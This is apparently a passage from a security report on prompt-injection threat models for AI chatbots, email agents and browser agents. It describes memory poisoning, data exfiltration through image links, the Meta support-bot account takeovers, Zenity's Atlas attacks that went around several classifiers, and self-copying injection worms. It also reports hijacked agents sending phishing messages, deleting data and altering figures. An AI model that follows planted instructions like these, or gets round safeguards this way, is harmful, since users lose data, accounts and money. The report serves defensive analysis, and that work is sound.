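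The payload in this experiment was in a retrieved document, so the results may not carry over to memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, found a similar difference between model families when the promotion was in a stored file. The file contained a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in all ten trials and GPT-5.2 in four, compared with one for Claude Haiku 4.5 and none for Claude Opus 4.7.

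### How a planted memory outlives its session

A chatbot with memory saves notes about its user and adds some of them to the context of later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this process with two equations. In the first session, the stored memories *M* become

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

where *U* is the user's input, including any attached document, and *W* is the mechanism that decides what to save. In a later session with a new input *U′*, the answer is

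*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

where *R* selects memories and *G* is the model that writes the answer. The attacker controls only a document inside *U* and takes no part in the later session. For the attack to work, *W* must save the false memory, *R* must select it and *G* must act on it.

Pulipaka and colleagues used one language model to write payloads and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents and goals. The false memories were either preferences and beliefs, such as a favourite brand, or rules about actions, such as where to upload the user's files. The table gives results for assistants that manage their own memory, and its last column shows how often a model acted on a stored rule when the user later made a related request.

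| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false rule about actions | Acted on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Sonnet resisted mainly by not saving the false memory, since it usually obeyed a rule once the rule was in memory. The software around a model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup like Claude's or Gemini's.

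When the later request was related to the memory, all three steps succeeded together in 41.0 to 73.9% of cases for preferences and beliefs, and in 3.0 to 66.0% for actions. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. An attacker who wants to influence purchases of running shoes therefore has to wait until the user asks about them, but does not need to know when that will be.

The researchers also tried attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 succeeded on each. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the method works on real products but don't show how often a new attempt would succeed. This selection also helps explain why Claude's score is so much higher than the 6.5% in the table.

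Gadgil and colleagues found it much harder to plant memories in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that keep their memory in ordinary text files. In early trials, the agents did not readily copy instructions from outside content into those files. This does not necessarily contradict Pulipaka and colleagues' results. A chatbot's memory tool exists to save facts about the user as they come up, while a coding agent may treat its instruction files as more privileged. Pulipaka and colleagues also refined their payloads extensively.

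Gadgil and colleagues put the payloads in memory files, as might happen if a user copied a configuration from a public website. One payload was a rule to add code that exposed the user's private login key to every new program file. In every trial, Opus 4.7 refused to follow the rule but left it in the memory file. In another test, it warned the user about a planted rule and offered to delete it, but usually did not delete it without permission. A weaker model that later used the same files could still follow the rule. Haiku 4.5 followed the login-key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because the code from the first session made the rule look normal.

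The GPT models more often deleted the login-key rule and wrote a safety rule in its place. But GPT-5.2 copied a different planted instruction into its most trusted file. That instruction was to install an outdated software package with known flaws. Each result comes from only ten trials, so small differences between models mean little. Even so, a test that records only whether the model obeyed would not show whether the payload is still there for the next session.

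A poisoned memory may also leave no sign in the finished work. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an expense summary that is complete and tidy but names the wrong company as the payee. They tested Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, each with two models. Once an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59 to 76% of later tasks. In about 56% of cases, it followed the rule, completed the task and behaved normally throughout. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made the rule easier to plant than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

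Planted memories can fade. In a separate test with Claude Code, the rate at which the agent followed a stored rule fell after four unrelated sessions, from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems after filling them with ordinary conversation history. Poisoning weakened in all five because the false memories competed with real ones, but it still affected later tasks in four. A new user with an almost empty memory may therefore be an easier target than someone who has used a chatbot for years.

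### Memory and connected accounts together

OpenAI had anticipated some of the danger of combining memory with connected accounts. According to Radware, ChatGPT could not save memories in a chat that used connected accounts, and it could not open an attacker's address that it had read from memory. But Radware researcher Zvika Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected account.

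In his attack, the user shared a file that planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory. One made ChatGPT read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The file had to work only once, and the user's later conversations then gave the attacker new information to steal. Keeping the instructions in an email might also have let the attacker change them later by sending another email.

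Babo could steal data once without using memory. An email could make ChatGPT send out data when the user asked for any help with Gmail. In another version, the email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same payload to each address. The data left through OpenAI's servers before the user saw an answer, so security software on the user's computer would have had little to detect. Babo reported the problems in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16.

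### "It only talks"

People often consider chatbots low risk because they produce only text, which cannot delete a file or transfer money by itself. This is mostly right for a chatbot with no added features, because an outsider can barely reach it.

When a chatbot displays links or images, showing an answer can send data to an attacker. The conversation itself may be worth stealing, because people ask chatbots about their health, work and families, and the chatbot's memory collects the details in one place. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude drew on stored memories, according to Willison. Criminals also want this material, and fake assistant extensions have copied it.

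An attacker who controls a chatbot's answer can also get the user to take actions that the chatbot cannot. Tenable's attack put a malicious link at the end of an otherwise ordinary summary. Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. Neither company tested how many people would click the link or follow the advice. The demonstrations show that an attacker can choose what the user reads, but the harm depends on the subject of the answer and on whether the user checks it.

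A false claim may be harder to check in a chatbot's answer than on a web page, which weakens the argument that the risk is low because any web page can contain false claims. The chatbot's answer, like a summary of an email, may leave out who made the claim. If the claim comes from a planted memory, the answer may have no source for the user to check, and the page used to plant the memory may have disappeared weeks earlier.

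### When the operator is the victim

Companies also run chatbots for their customers. These change the threat model because the user may be the attacker and the company may be the victim.

| Question | Personal chatbot | Company's support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | The author of a page, file, email or link | A customer, or someone posing as one |
| What access do they have? | Text that the chatbot reads, or a link that the user clicks | The chat box, as often as they like |
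| What do they know? | Usually the product, rarely the conversation | How the chatbot responds to each attempt |
| What do they want? | Private data, promotion or a deceived user | Another customer's account or records, or an improper refund |
| Which assets are in reach? | The conversation, memory and connected accounts | Customer records and any changes the chatbot can make |
| Whom does the system trust? | The user and the provider | The company and its staff, but not the customer |
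| What must the victim do? | Ask a question, share a file or click a link | Nothing beyond keeping the service open |

By the end of May 2026, attackers had used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) describes how the attackers made their connection appear to come from the account owner's region, started a password reset and asked the chatbot to change the account's email address. The chatbot sent a one-time code to the new address, so the code could prove only that the attacker controlled that address.

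The victims included the Obama White House's dormant account, the retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force. Meta issued an emergency patch. It confirmed in a notice to the state of Maine that hackers had likely hijacked 20,225 accounts (Roth, 2026, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*). Tenable's and Radware's findings were demonstrations, whereas this attack harmed thousands of people who had not used the chatbot.

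Willison (2026) thinks the case barely qualifies as prompt injection, and blames Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one step. His view fits the narrow definition, because changing an email address was part of the chatbot's job and the attackers did not need to replace the developer's instructions. The chatbot was still a confused deputy, since it used Meta's authority over an account for someone who had none. Meta needed ordinary software to confirm that the person asking owned the account before the chatbot could change anything. Training the chatbot to resist injections would not have helped.

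Attackers can also target a company through a form that doesn't appear to be connected to a chatbot. In September 2025, Willison described ForcedLeak, an attack by the security company Noma on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. A stranger entered a payload in a form for potential customers, and it was saved as a sales lead. When an employee later asked the assistant about that lead, the assistant collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in the address of an image.

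Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one domain on its list had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the assistant from producing links to untrusted domains. The employee had done nothing wrong. Monitoring customers' chats would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker had never used the assistant.

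## The three threat models compared and combined

The table compares a typical version of each product. The browser agent is logged in to several websites, the email agent works only inside a mailbox, and the chatbot has web search and memory but no connected accounts.

| | Browser agent | Email agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest entry point | A comment on a page the agent reads | One email | A web page that its search finds |
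| Can the attacker choose the victim? | Only by getting that person's agent to visit the page | Yes, with an address | Only by getting that person to click a link or share a file |
| What must the victim do? | Give the agent a task that leads to the page | Use the agent on their mail, or nothing if it reads mail on arrival | Ask about a subject the page covers |
| Secrets in reach | Private pages on every logged-in site | All the mail the agent can search, including password-reset links | The conversation, uploaded files and stored memories |
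| Actions in reach | Most things the user can do on those sites | Sending, drafting and deleting mail | Writing an answer or saving a memory |
| Ways out for data | Forms, posts and web addresses the agent opens | Sent mail, and images or links in answers | Images or links in answers, and pages the chatbot opens |
| Persistence | Changed account settings, and memory if the agent has it | The email itself, until someone deletes it | Saved memories |
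| Assumption whose failure does most harm | The agent keeps the contents of different sites apart | Only the user can make the agent send mail | Displaying an answer is harmless |

The last row is a judgement about where a designer should look first, based on how much an attacker gains if each assumption is wrong.

### One stranger, three assistants

Suppose a stranger knows Dana's email address and owns one web page, but knows nothing about her job, her accounts or the software she uses.

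The email agent is the easiest for the stranger to reach, because they need only Dana's address to get text into its context. They send a message and wait for Dana to ask about her recent mail. If the payload works and the agent can send messages, they can obtain any email the agent can find. They can also request a password reset at a shop where Dana registered with this address and have the agent forward the link. They cannot use her bank's website, because this agent has no browser, and a reset link will not get them into an account that also requires a code from her phone. If the agent can read and draft but not send, the stranger could still receive the data through an image in the agent's answer that loads from their web page, as in EchoLeak.

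The browser agent reads the stranger's page only when something leads it there. The stranger could email Dana a link, but she would have to open it and ask the agent about the page. They could also wait for a search to lead her agent there, though the search would more probably lead someone else's agent to the page. If Dana's agent reaches the page, the stranger may gain more than they could from the mailbox, such as private messages from a social network or an order from a shop. But they have to guess which sites she uses, and they get nothing from a site where she is logged out.

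The email address is nearly useless against the chatbot. The stranger could send Dana a link with a pre-filled prompt, but she would have to click it, and some chatbots would then wait for her to submit the prompt. Otherwise, the page would have to appear in the chatbot's search results for a question Dana asks. The stranger could then influence the answer and perhaps plant a memory. They could learn what she had said only if the chatbot also loaded an image or opened a web address that carried the data. They could not read her mail or buy anything unless the answer persuaded Dana to help them.

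Which agents are easier for a stranger to attack depends on the stranger's resources. Someone who can comment on a popular forum but has no one's email address cannot reach any mailbox directly, but might reach thousands of browser agents.

### When one product has several threat models

Dana may not keep the three assistants separate. If she opens her webmail in the browser and asks the browser agent to handle her email, the stranger's email reaches an agent that can also use her other accounts. The stranger can then attack that agent without Dana visiting the stranger's page.

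OpenAI's post about hardening Atlas lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media and arbitrary web pages among the places where a browser agent may encounter hostile instructions. Gizmodo reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, an automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox, and the agent read it while drafting an out-of-office message. The agent then sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

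Zenity demonstrated a larger theft through Claude's Chrome extension, using an email and a server, resources much like the stranger's. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user only had to ask Claude to summarise the latest emails. One of them led Claude to load code from the attacker's server, which ran with the user's logins, copied the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. In another version, the attacker started a login or password reset at Slack or X, and the agent watched Gmail for the verification code and passed it on. Notebookcheck reported that the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Zenity reported the findings in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative". In August, SecurityWeek described them as unpatched.

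The same extension gave another kind of attacker access to mail. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security used a second browser extension to forge a click on one of Claude's nine built-in tasks. Claude did not check whether the click came from a person, and it would read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, silently if the user had let it act without asking. Like BragJack, this attack needs a malicious extension already in the victim's browser.

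A chatbot with connected accounts has the entry points of both an email agent and a browser agent. Radware's attacks on ChatGPT could start with an email. They involved ChatGPT's connectors, which many people were about to receive because the feature left beta in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

Memory can also carry an attack from one product to another. eWeek's *ChatGPT Atlas Vulnerability Turns AI Browser Into Weapon* (2025) reports LayerX's finding that an attacker could use Atlas to put hidden commands in ChatGPT's memory. Data scientist Håkon Måløy found a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot, where a web page could plant a memory when the user asked for a summary. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the memory then persisted across the user's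 web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed that flaw for all its customers.

Some assistants fit none of the table's columns. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) describes an attack by SafeBreach Labs in which Gemini read a phone notification containing a WhatsApp message and followed the instructions in it. A designer who treated Gemini as a chatbot, or as a chatbot with email, would have missed this entry point.

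Combining two products creates attack routes that neither had alone. Suppose a browser agent and an email agent each have two entry points, three assets and two ways to send data out. Each then has at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes from the attacker's text to stolen data, or 24 between them. An assistant with all of these features has up to 4 × 6 × 4 = 96, because text that enters by email can now lead to theft from a website. Many of those routes may not work in practice, but a designer cannot rule them out by checking the two original products separately. A list of what a product can read, reach and send is therefore a better guide to its threat model than the product's name.

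### How a newsletter led to WhatsApp

Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on what the company calls the most hardened AI browser it has tested. Zenity presented them at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Both started with a comment that anyone could have posted under a popular post on X.

In the first attack, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment directed Atlas to the attackers' page, which looked like a signup form but included extra steps supposedly required before signing up. To complete them, Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because Atlas was using the account as its owner would.

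In the second attack, Atlas went to Amazon, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attackers'. It then stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to make it click the button but never succeeded. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

| Safeguard | How it worked | What happened |
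|---|---|---|
| Check on page content | A classifier judged each visible part of the page | It stopped a crude page but missed a more polished one |
| Injection filter | A classifier looked for malicious instructions | It was much weaker outside English |
| Sensitive-site check | A classifier judged whether the user wanted to act on the site | It stopped early attempts and later let Atlas through |
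| Confirmation before sending | An instruction in Atlas's system prompt | The attackers' text claimed that the user had already agreed |
| Block on the purchase button | A fixed rule in software | It held, but Rufus completed the order |

Unlike the purchase block, the safeguards that failed all relied on a model's judgement about what a page meant or what the user wanted. Atlas also had no access to the user's files, another fixed limit, whereas Zenity had been able to reach local files through Comet with a calendar invitation. This supports Zenity's preference for limits in code. The classifiers' protection is harder to judge because Zenity reports no success rates. They may stop many less patient attackers, since Zenity had to work around several of them before its attack succeeded.

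Atlas's interface marked WhatsApp as sensitive throughout the first attack. A user watching the screen might have intervened, but people often use an agent so that they do not have to watch.

Zenity reported both attacks on January 11, 2026. On February 17, OpenAI acknowledged the report and the risks of prompt injection in agents. Zenity says there is no patch, because browser agents are meant to read content and act on it. But in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that the company deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the same protections cover browsing in the new ChatGPT app. OpenAI retired Atlas on August 9, four days after the conference talk.

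Both statements could be true. An update can stop the attacks Zenity demonstrated without removing the agent's ability to act on one site after reading another. Zenity's account includes no test of the updated browser, so it does not show whether the same attacks would work on Atlas's successor.

### Attacks that pass through a second assistant

Rufus received an order request from the customer's logged-in session and placed the order as designed. Nobody had injected anything into Rufus itself. Atlas was a confused deputy for its user, and Rufus then became one too, because it used Amazon's authority to place orders for someone who had no right to request them.

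OpenAI's rule covered only clicking the button, while the user needed protection from any order they had not approved. The rule would have been enough if the button had been the only way to buy, but Amazon had added another way that OpenAI did not control. Amazon could have asked the customer to confirm an order to a new address, but Rufus had no access to the comment on X and no obvious reason to flag Atlas's request. A browser agent's list of possible actions therefore has to include whatever other assistants will do at its request.

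An attack can also pass between agents inside a single product. Earlier examples include the instructions that went from SearchGPT's answer into ChatGPT, and from Gemini's calendar agent to its main model. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) suggests several reasons why dividing work between agents may help an attacker. An agent may trust a message from another agent more than the same message from a website. Each agent also sees only part of the task, so the one that fills in a login form may not know which site the user asked for. When agents summarise material for each other, they can leave out a warning or a limit set by the user.

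They tested this by running the same tasks with one agent and with a team, keeping the model, tools and browser the same. The attacker controlled only web pages. Two attacks aimed to steal passwords and login tokens, and the team was much more vulnerable to each than the single agent was in at least one combination of model and settings. A third attack made the agents hand a task back and forth until the system failed. It succeeded 80% of the time on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected it 92% of the time.

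A single agent cannot hand work to itself in this way, so the 80% figure shows a new kind of failure but doesn't show that teams are less safe overall. Malla and Siby found that resistance depended mostly on the model. Adding warnings to the prompts cut one model's rate from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly.

### Injections that copy themselves

A prompt injection can spread like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, if each assistant that follows it also passes it on. In the WhatsApp attack, each contact received a request to sign up for the newsletter too. A contact who gave that task to a vulnerable browser agent could have become the next victim, while one who signed up by hand would not have passed the attack on. Zenity demonstrated only the first round.

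Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the first well-known example and called it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They attacked email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a store of past messages and adds the relevant ones to the model's context. The payload had three parts: text to make the model obey it, an instruction to repeat the whole payload in the output, and a harmful task. It spread in four steps:

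1. The assistant automatically stored an incoming email containing the payload.
2. When the assistant later drafted a message, its search retrieved that email.
3. The model copied the payload into the draft, along with private details from the victim's other mail.
4. The recipient's assistant stored the new message, and the process could start again.

The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. It adds that the attack needed no click but did need software that stored, retrieved and processed mail automatically. The researchers ran the experiment in a controlled setting, and the worm never spread through public email.

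A reply normally returns the payload to its sender, who gains nothing from receiving it again. But the payload stayed in the store, so the assistant could retrieve it later while writing to someone new.

### What spread requires

A self-copying injection needs five conditions to keep spreading:

- assistants read material from other people during ordinary work;
- the model follows the payload and copies it accurately enough to work again;
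- the copy reaches a place that other people's assistants read, such as an inbox or a shared folder;
- enough of those assistants are vulnerable to the same payload;
- each infected assistant infects more than one other, on average.

The last condition comes from the study of epidemics. Let *n* be the number of new people who receive the payload from each infected assistant, *v* the share of them who use a vulnerable assistant, and *p* the chance that one message infects such an assistant. The average number of new infections is then

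*R* = *n* × *v* × *p*

An outbreak tends to grow while *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. Morris II's rate of about one in five gives a *p* of 0.2, so if every recipient were vulnerable, an infected assistant would have to reach more than five new people. If only 36% were vulnerable, the share in Menlo's survey who had let an agent into their email, it would have to reach at least 14. Both figures are low estimates, because people use different products and a payload that works on one may fail on another. An attack that messages a whole contact list, as Zenity's did, could still make *n* large enough for the outbreak to grow.

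Researchers have since shown longer chains. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spread over several hops between copies of the agent OpenClaw, which ran their real code on a test network. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a chain of three hops between different agent frameworks. Its payloads were built to survive summarising and paraphrasing, and travelled in files that the agents kept between sessions. These results make it less likely that differences between products would stop a worm, although laboratory tests are weak evidence about *v* among real users.

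Documents can also carry a payload. Måløy hid instructions in a Word file that made Copilot halve the financial figures in a report and copy the instructions into the new document. The chain continued after he removed the original file, because each new document contained the instructions. Copilot could also find an infected file on its own while searching the user's OneDrive. Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026. He bypassed the first fix by rewording the payload. The second fix was a change of model on July 14, and he had bypassed it by the next day. This attack depends on people drafting new documents from old ones, so it would probably spread more slowly than an email worm, but it could survive in a shared folder for years.

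OpenAI found self-copying injections in its own models in June 2026 and published the result on September 25. Cross (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that GPT-Red, an automated system for attacking the company's models, produced them in simulated tasks. In one task, an agent answering an email copied the entire original message into its reply, including the payload. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and copied the attack into a file. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and a third attack, in the messaging app Slack, worked on GPT-5.5.

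CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made self-copying an explicit goal of GPT-Red's attacks, so the finding does not suggest that ordinary injections will start to spread by accident. OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, but not a second agent receiving it and passing it on. The company has seen no sign of such attacks in real incidents, and it now trains new models to resist them.

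An assistant can help a worm spread even if it cannot send mail. Nassi and colleagues outline a version for Gemini in which the assistant opens a web address containing the user's contacts, and the attacker's server then emails the payload to each of them. They demonstrated the theft of email subjects through a web address but did not build the whole worm. Unlike Morris II, this worm would stop spreading if someone shut down the server.

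In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler worries about timing. He imagines an attacker who spends months collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where assistants might read text, then attacks once enough people have connected an assistant. In the formula, the attacker is waiting for *v* to rise. An attacker with a long enough list could reach many victims without self-copying, so the list alone does not explain why they would want a worm.

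A worm's messages come from people the victim knows, so they can get past a calendar that accepts invitations only from known senders, or an email agent that reads only trusted contacts. They may also weaken defences that depend on spotting outsiders. Måløy showed that external emails could make Outlook's Copilot alter calendar times in a summary and insert internal material into replies. Microsoft's fix required companies to switch on a label for external senders. But a worm that had infected one employee's assistant would send its next messages to colleagues from inside the company, where that label does not apply.

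## How likely an attack is to succeed

Researchers report how likely an injection is to work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached a stated goal under stated conditions. The rate was about 20% for Morris II, and in tests of other assistants it has ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The rate means very little without its threat model, because it depends on who attacks, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

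Figures for a single model can vary widely, as they do for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks. *Harness Matters* tested the same model inside six open-source web agents.

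| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contest, per attempt | A harmful action, usually with no sign of it in the agent's reply | 0.5% |
| Contest, per scenario | At least one success by anybody | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Benchmark, one try | A successful attack | 4.7% |
| Benchmark, 100 tries | At least one successful attack | 63% |
| Web agents, injected pages | An unsafe action, leaving out tasks the agent could not do | 36% |

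The top row makes attacks look less likely to succeed than the fourth does, though both are accurate. Even the 0.5% may overstate or understate a real attacker's chances. The contestants saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on what a real attacker would achieve in one turn. But the average also includes beginners' attempts and experts' early drafts, so a skilled attacker's finished payload might succeed much more often.

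### Starting an attack and finishing it

An agent can begin to follow an attacker's instructions and still do no harm. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents began to follow the instructions separately from how often they did harm. The tests used working copies of GitLab, a site for hosting code, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker could write a post, comment or bug report but could not change the page around it or create pop-ups. Each agent faced 84 cases, which combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project, with ordinary user tasks and two styles of payload.

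The "intermediate" rate is the share of cases in which the agent switched from the user's task to the attacker's. GPT-4o judged this from the agent's reasoning and actions. The "end-to-end" rate is the share in which the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted, as checked by a program. In the paper's detailed results, the intermediate rate ranged from 16.7 to 85.7% and the end-to-end rate from 0 to 16.7%. GPT-4o with a warning in its system prompt had the lowest rates, switching to the attacker's task in 14 of the 84 cases and never achieving the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 had the highest, switching in 72 cases and achieving the goal in 14.

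Evtimov and colleagues call the gap "security through incompetence". Most of the goals took several steps, and hijacked agents often got lost or clicked on something irrelevant. If that fully explains the gap, the protection should disappear as agents improve, and o1's results fit that prediction.

Later evidence suggests a second cause. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues tried to make agents delete their user's forum account. GPT-4o adopted this goal in all five runs but completed it only once, while GPT-4.1 adopted it in four runs and completed it in all four. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible step. Some of the gap between adopting the goal and completing it was therefore due to caution late in the attack, which better models might keep.

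The main WASP results also assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can mention it. When the payload did not mention the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet strayed from the task in 32% of cases instead of 50%, and the share of attacks completed fell from 3.6% to zero.

WASP tested models from early 2025 or before. Tests of newer models use different attacks, so their results do not simply extend WASP's two ranges. *Harness Matters*, which counts only completed unsafe actions, found that about 36% of injections succeeded against each of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Many of those actions took a single step, such as filling in a form field, and were easier to complete than deleting a project. The best models of mid-2026 follow injected instructions much less often, but an agent that does follow them is now far more likely to be able to carry them out.

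### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker uses payloads written before they saw the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the payload after seeing what fails. Tests with fixed attackers are easy to run and repeat, and for years most evaluations of published defences relied on them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting, which marks outside text, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose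 from 2% to 96%.

A persistent attacker can beat a defence without knowing how it works, but that knowledge can raise the success rate. A defence called MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats any repeated tool call as a sign of injection. An attacker using automated search beat it 76% of the time without knowing anything about it, and the rate was 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

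The attackers had ample resources. One automated method had 160 tries at each case, spread over 32 sessions of five rounds. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%, counting a challenge as beaten if at least one participant succeeded. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider the resources an attack requires, so their rates do not estimate what an ordinary criminal would achieve. They do show that a 1% success rate for old payloads is almost no guide to the success rate for new ones.

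Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Mozilla, automated the whole process for web agents. Their system, also called MUZZLE, works in three stages:

1. It runs the agent on an ordinary task and notes which parts of each page the agent reads and an outsider could write.
2. It writes a payload for the most promising place, using what the agent was thinking when it got there.
3. It runs the agent again, works out why any failure happened, and changes the payload or the place.

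In reported tests of two open-source agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, the agents adopted the attacker's goal in 71 of 100 runs and completed it in 44. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a Qwen model and were tested on copies of four web applications. The attacker studies a copy of the agent on their own computer, and then needs only an ordinary account on the target site. A typical successful run took about 15 minutes. In one attack, a reply to a classified advert led the agent to log in to an unrelated database and delete a table of orders.

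MUZZLE's payloads had a success rate of 87%, compared with 20% for the fixed template from WASP. The researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, which favours MUZZLE. The models were old, and neither agent had a dedicated defence against injection.

In both studies, the attacker could try repeatedly against the case used to measure success. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead let an AI system practise on one set of cases and then gave it a single try at each new one. Before each practice attack, the system had to write down why the attack should work and what evidence would prove that explanation wrong. It kept only explanations that repeated tests confirmed. After 594 practice attacks on Claude Code and 634 on Codex, it succeeded in 47.0% of new cases, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

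The two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, were running the Chinese open models MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results are only weak evidence about Claude or GPT. The 47.0% also includes many cases in which the user was the attacker. In the one group of tests that contained only indirect injections, attacks succeeded 25% of the time against Claude Code and 20% against Codex. Published payloads for the same tests, replayed unchanged, had succeeded 11% and 5% of the time.

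Practice therefore more than doubled the success rate for indirect injection. Automation alone was less effective, since the published payloads averaged 37% across all the tests, more than any rival search method. Of the three studies, this one most closely models an attack in which someone practises on their own account and then sends the victim one email.

### The software around the model

A web agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that shows the model each page and turns its decisions into clicks and typing. *Harness Matters* ran the same attacks on seven models in six harnesses to measure how much the harness changes the outcome. Each attack had a matching harmless task. The study left out cases where an agent failed both, so that inability to do a task would not count as resistance to an attack.

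| Harness | Success rate of prompt injection, all models |
|---|---|
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% |
| Browser Use, reading text | 35.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% |
| Browser Use, reading screenshots | 40.6% |
| SeeAct | 49.4% |

Skyvern 2.0 was the best of the six agents at completing tasks, but injections succeeded against it five times as often as against its predecessor. The study also tested harmful user requests and deceptive page designs. Across all the attacks, GPT-4o avoided the unsafe action 84% of the time when it ran in Agent-E and 43% of the time in Skyvern 2.0.

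The harness can change which of two models resists more attacks. In Skyvern 1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 92% of attacks and GPT-4o resisted 62%, but in Agent-E, Opus resisted 75% and GPT-4o resisted 84%. Agent-E's planner worked from summaries written by another part of the agent and could mistake an injected step for part of the user's task. When the researchers also showed the planner the user's original request, it stopped 44% of the web attacks that reached it, up from 19%.

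Agents sometimes took the unsafe action without any injected text. The researchers included pages with a suspicious element, such as a credit card field on a form for choosing courses, but no instruction to fill it in. SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.0% of these pages, compared with 49.4% of the pages with an explicit payload. Most of its apparent injection successes may therefore have come from the agent filling in every field it saw. Without this comparison, an evaluator would attribute all of them to the payload.

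Two commercial agents resisted injections better than most of the open-source ones. Injections succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Computer Use, running the small Haiku 4.5 model, and 14.3% of the time against Gemini Computer Use. All of these attacks came from earlier research, so the rates apply to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the agent.

### What the developers report

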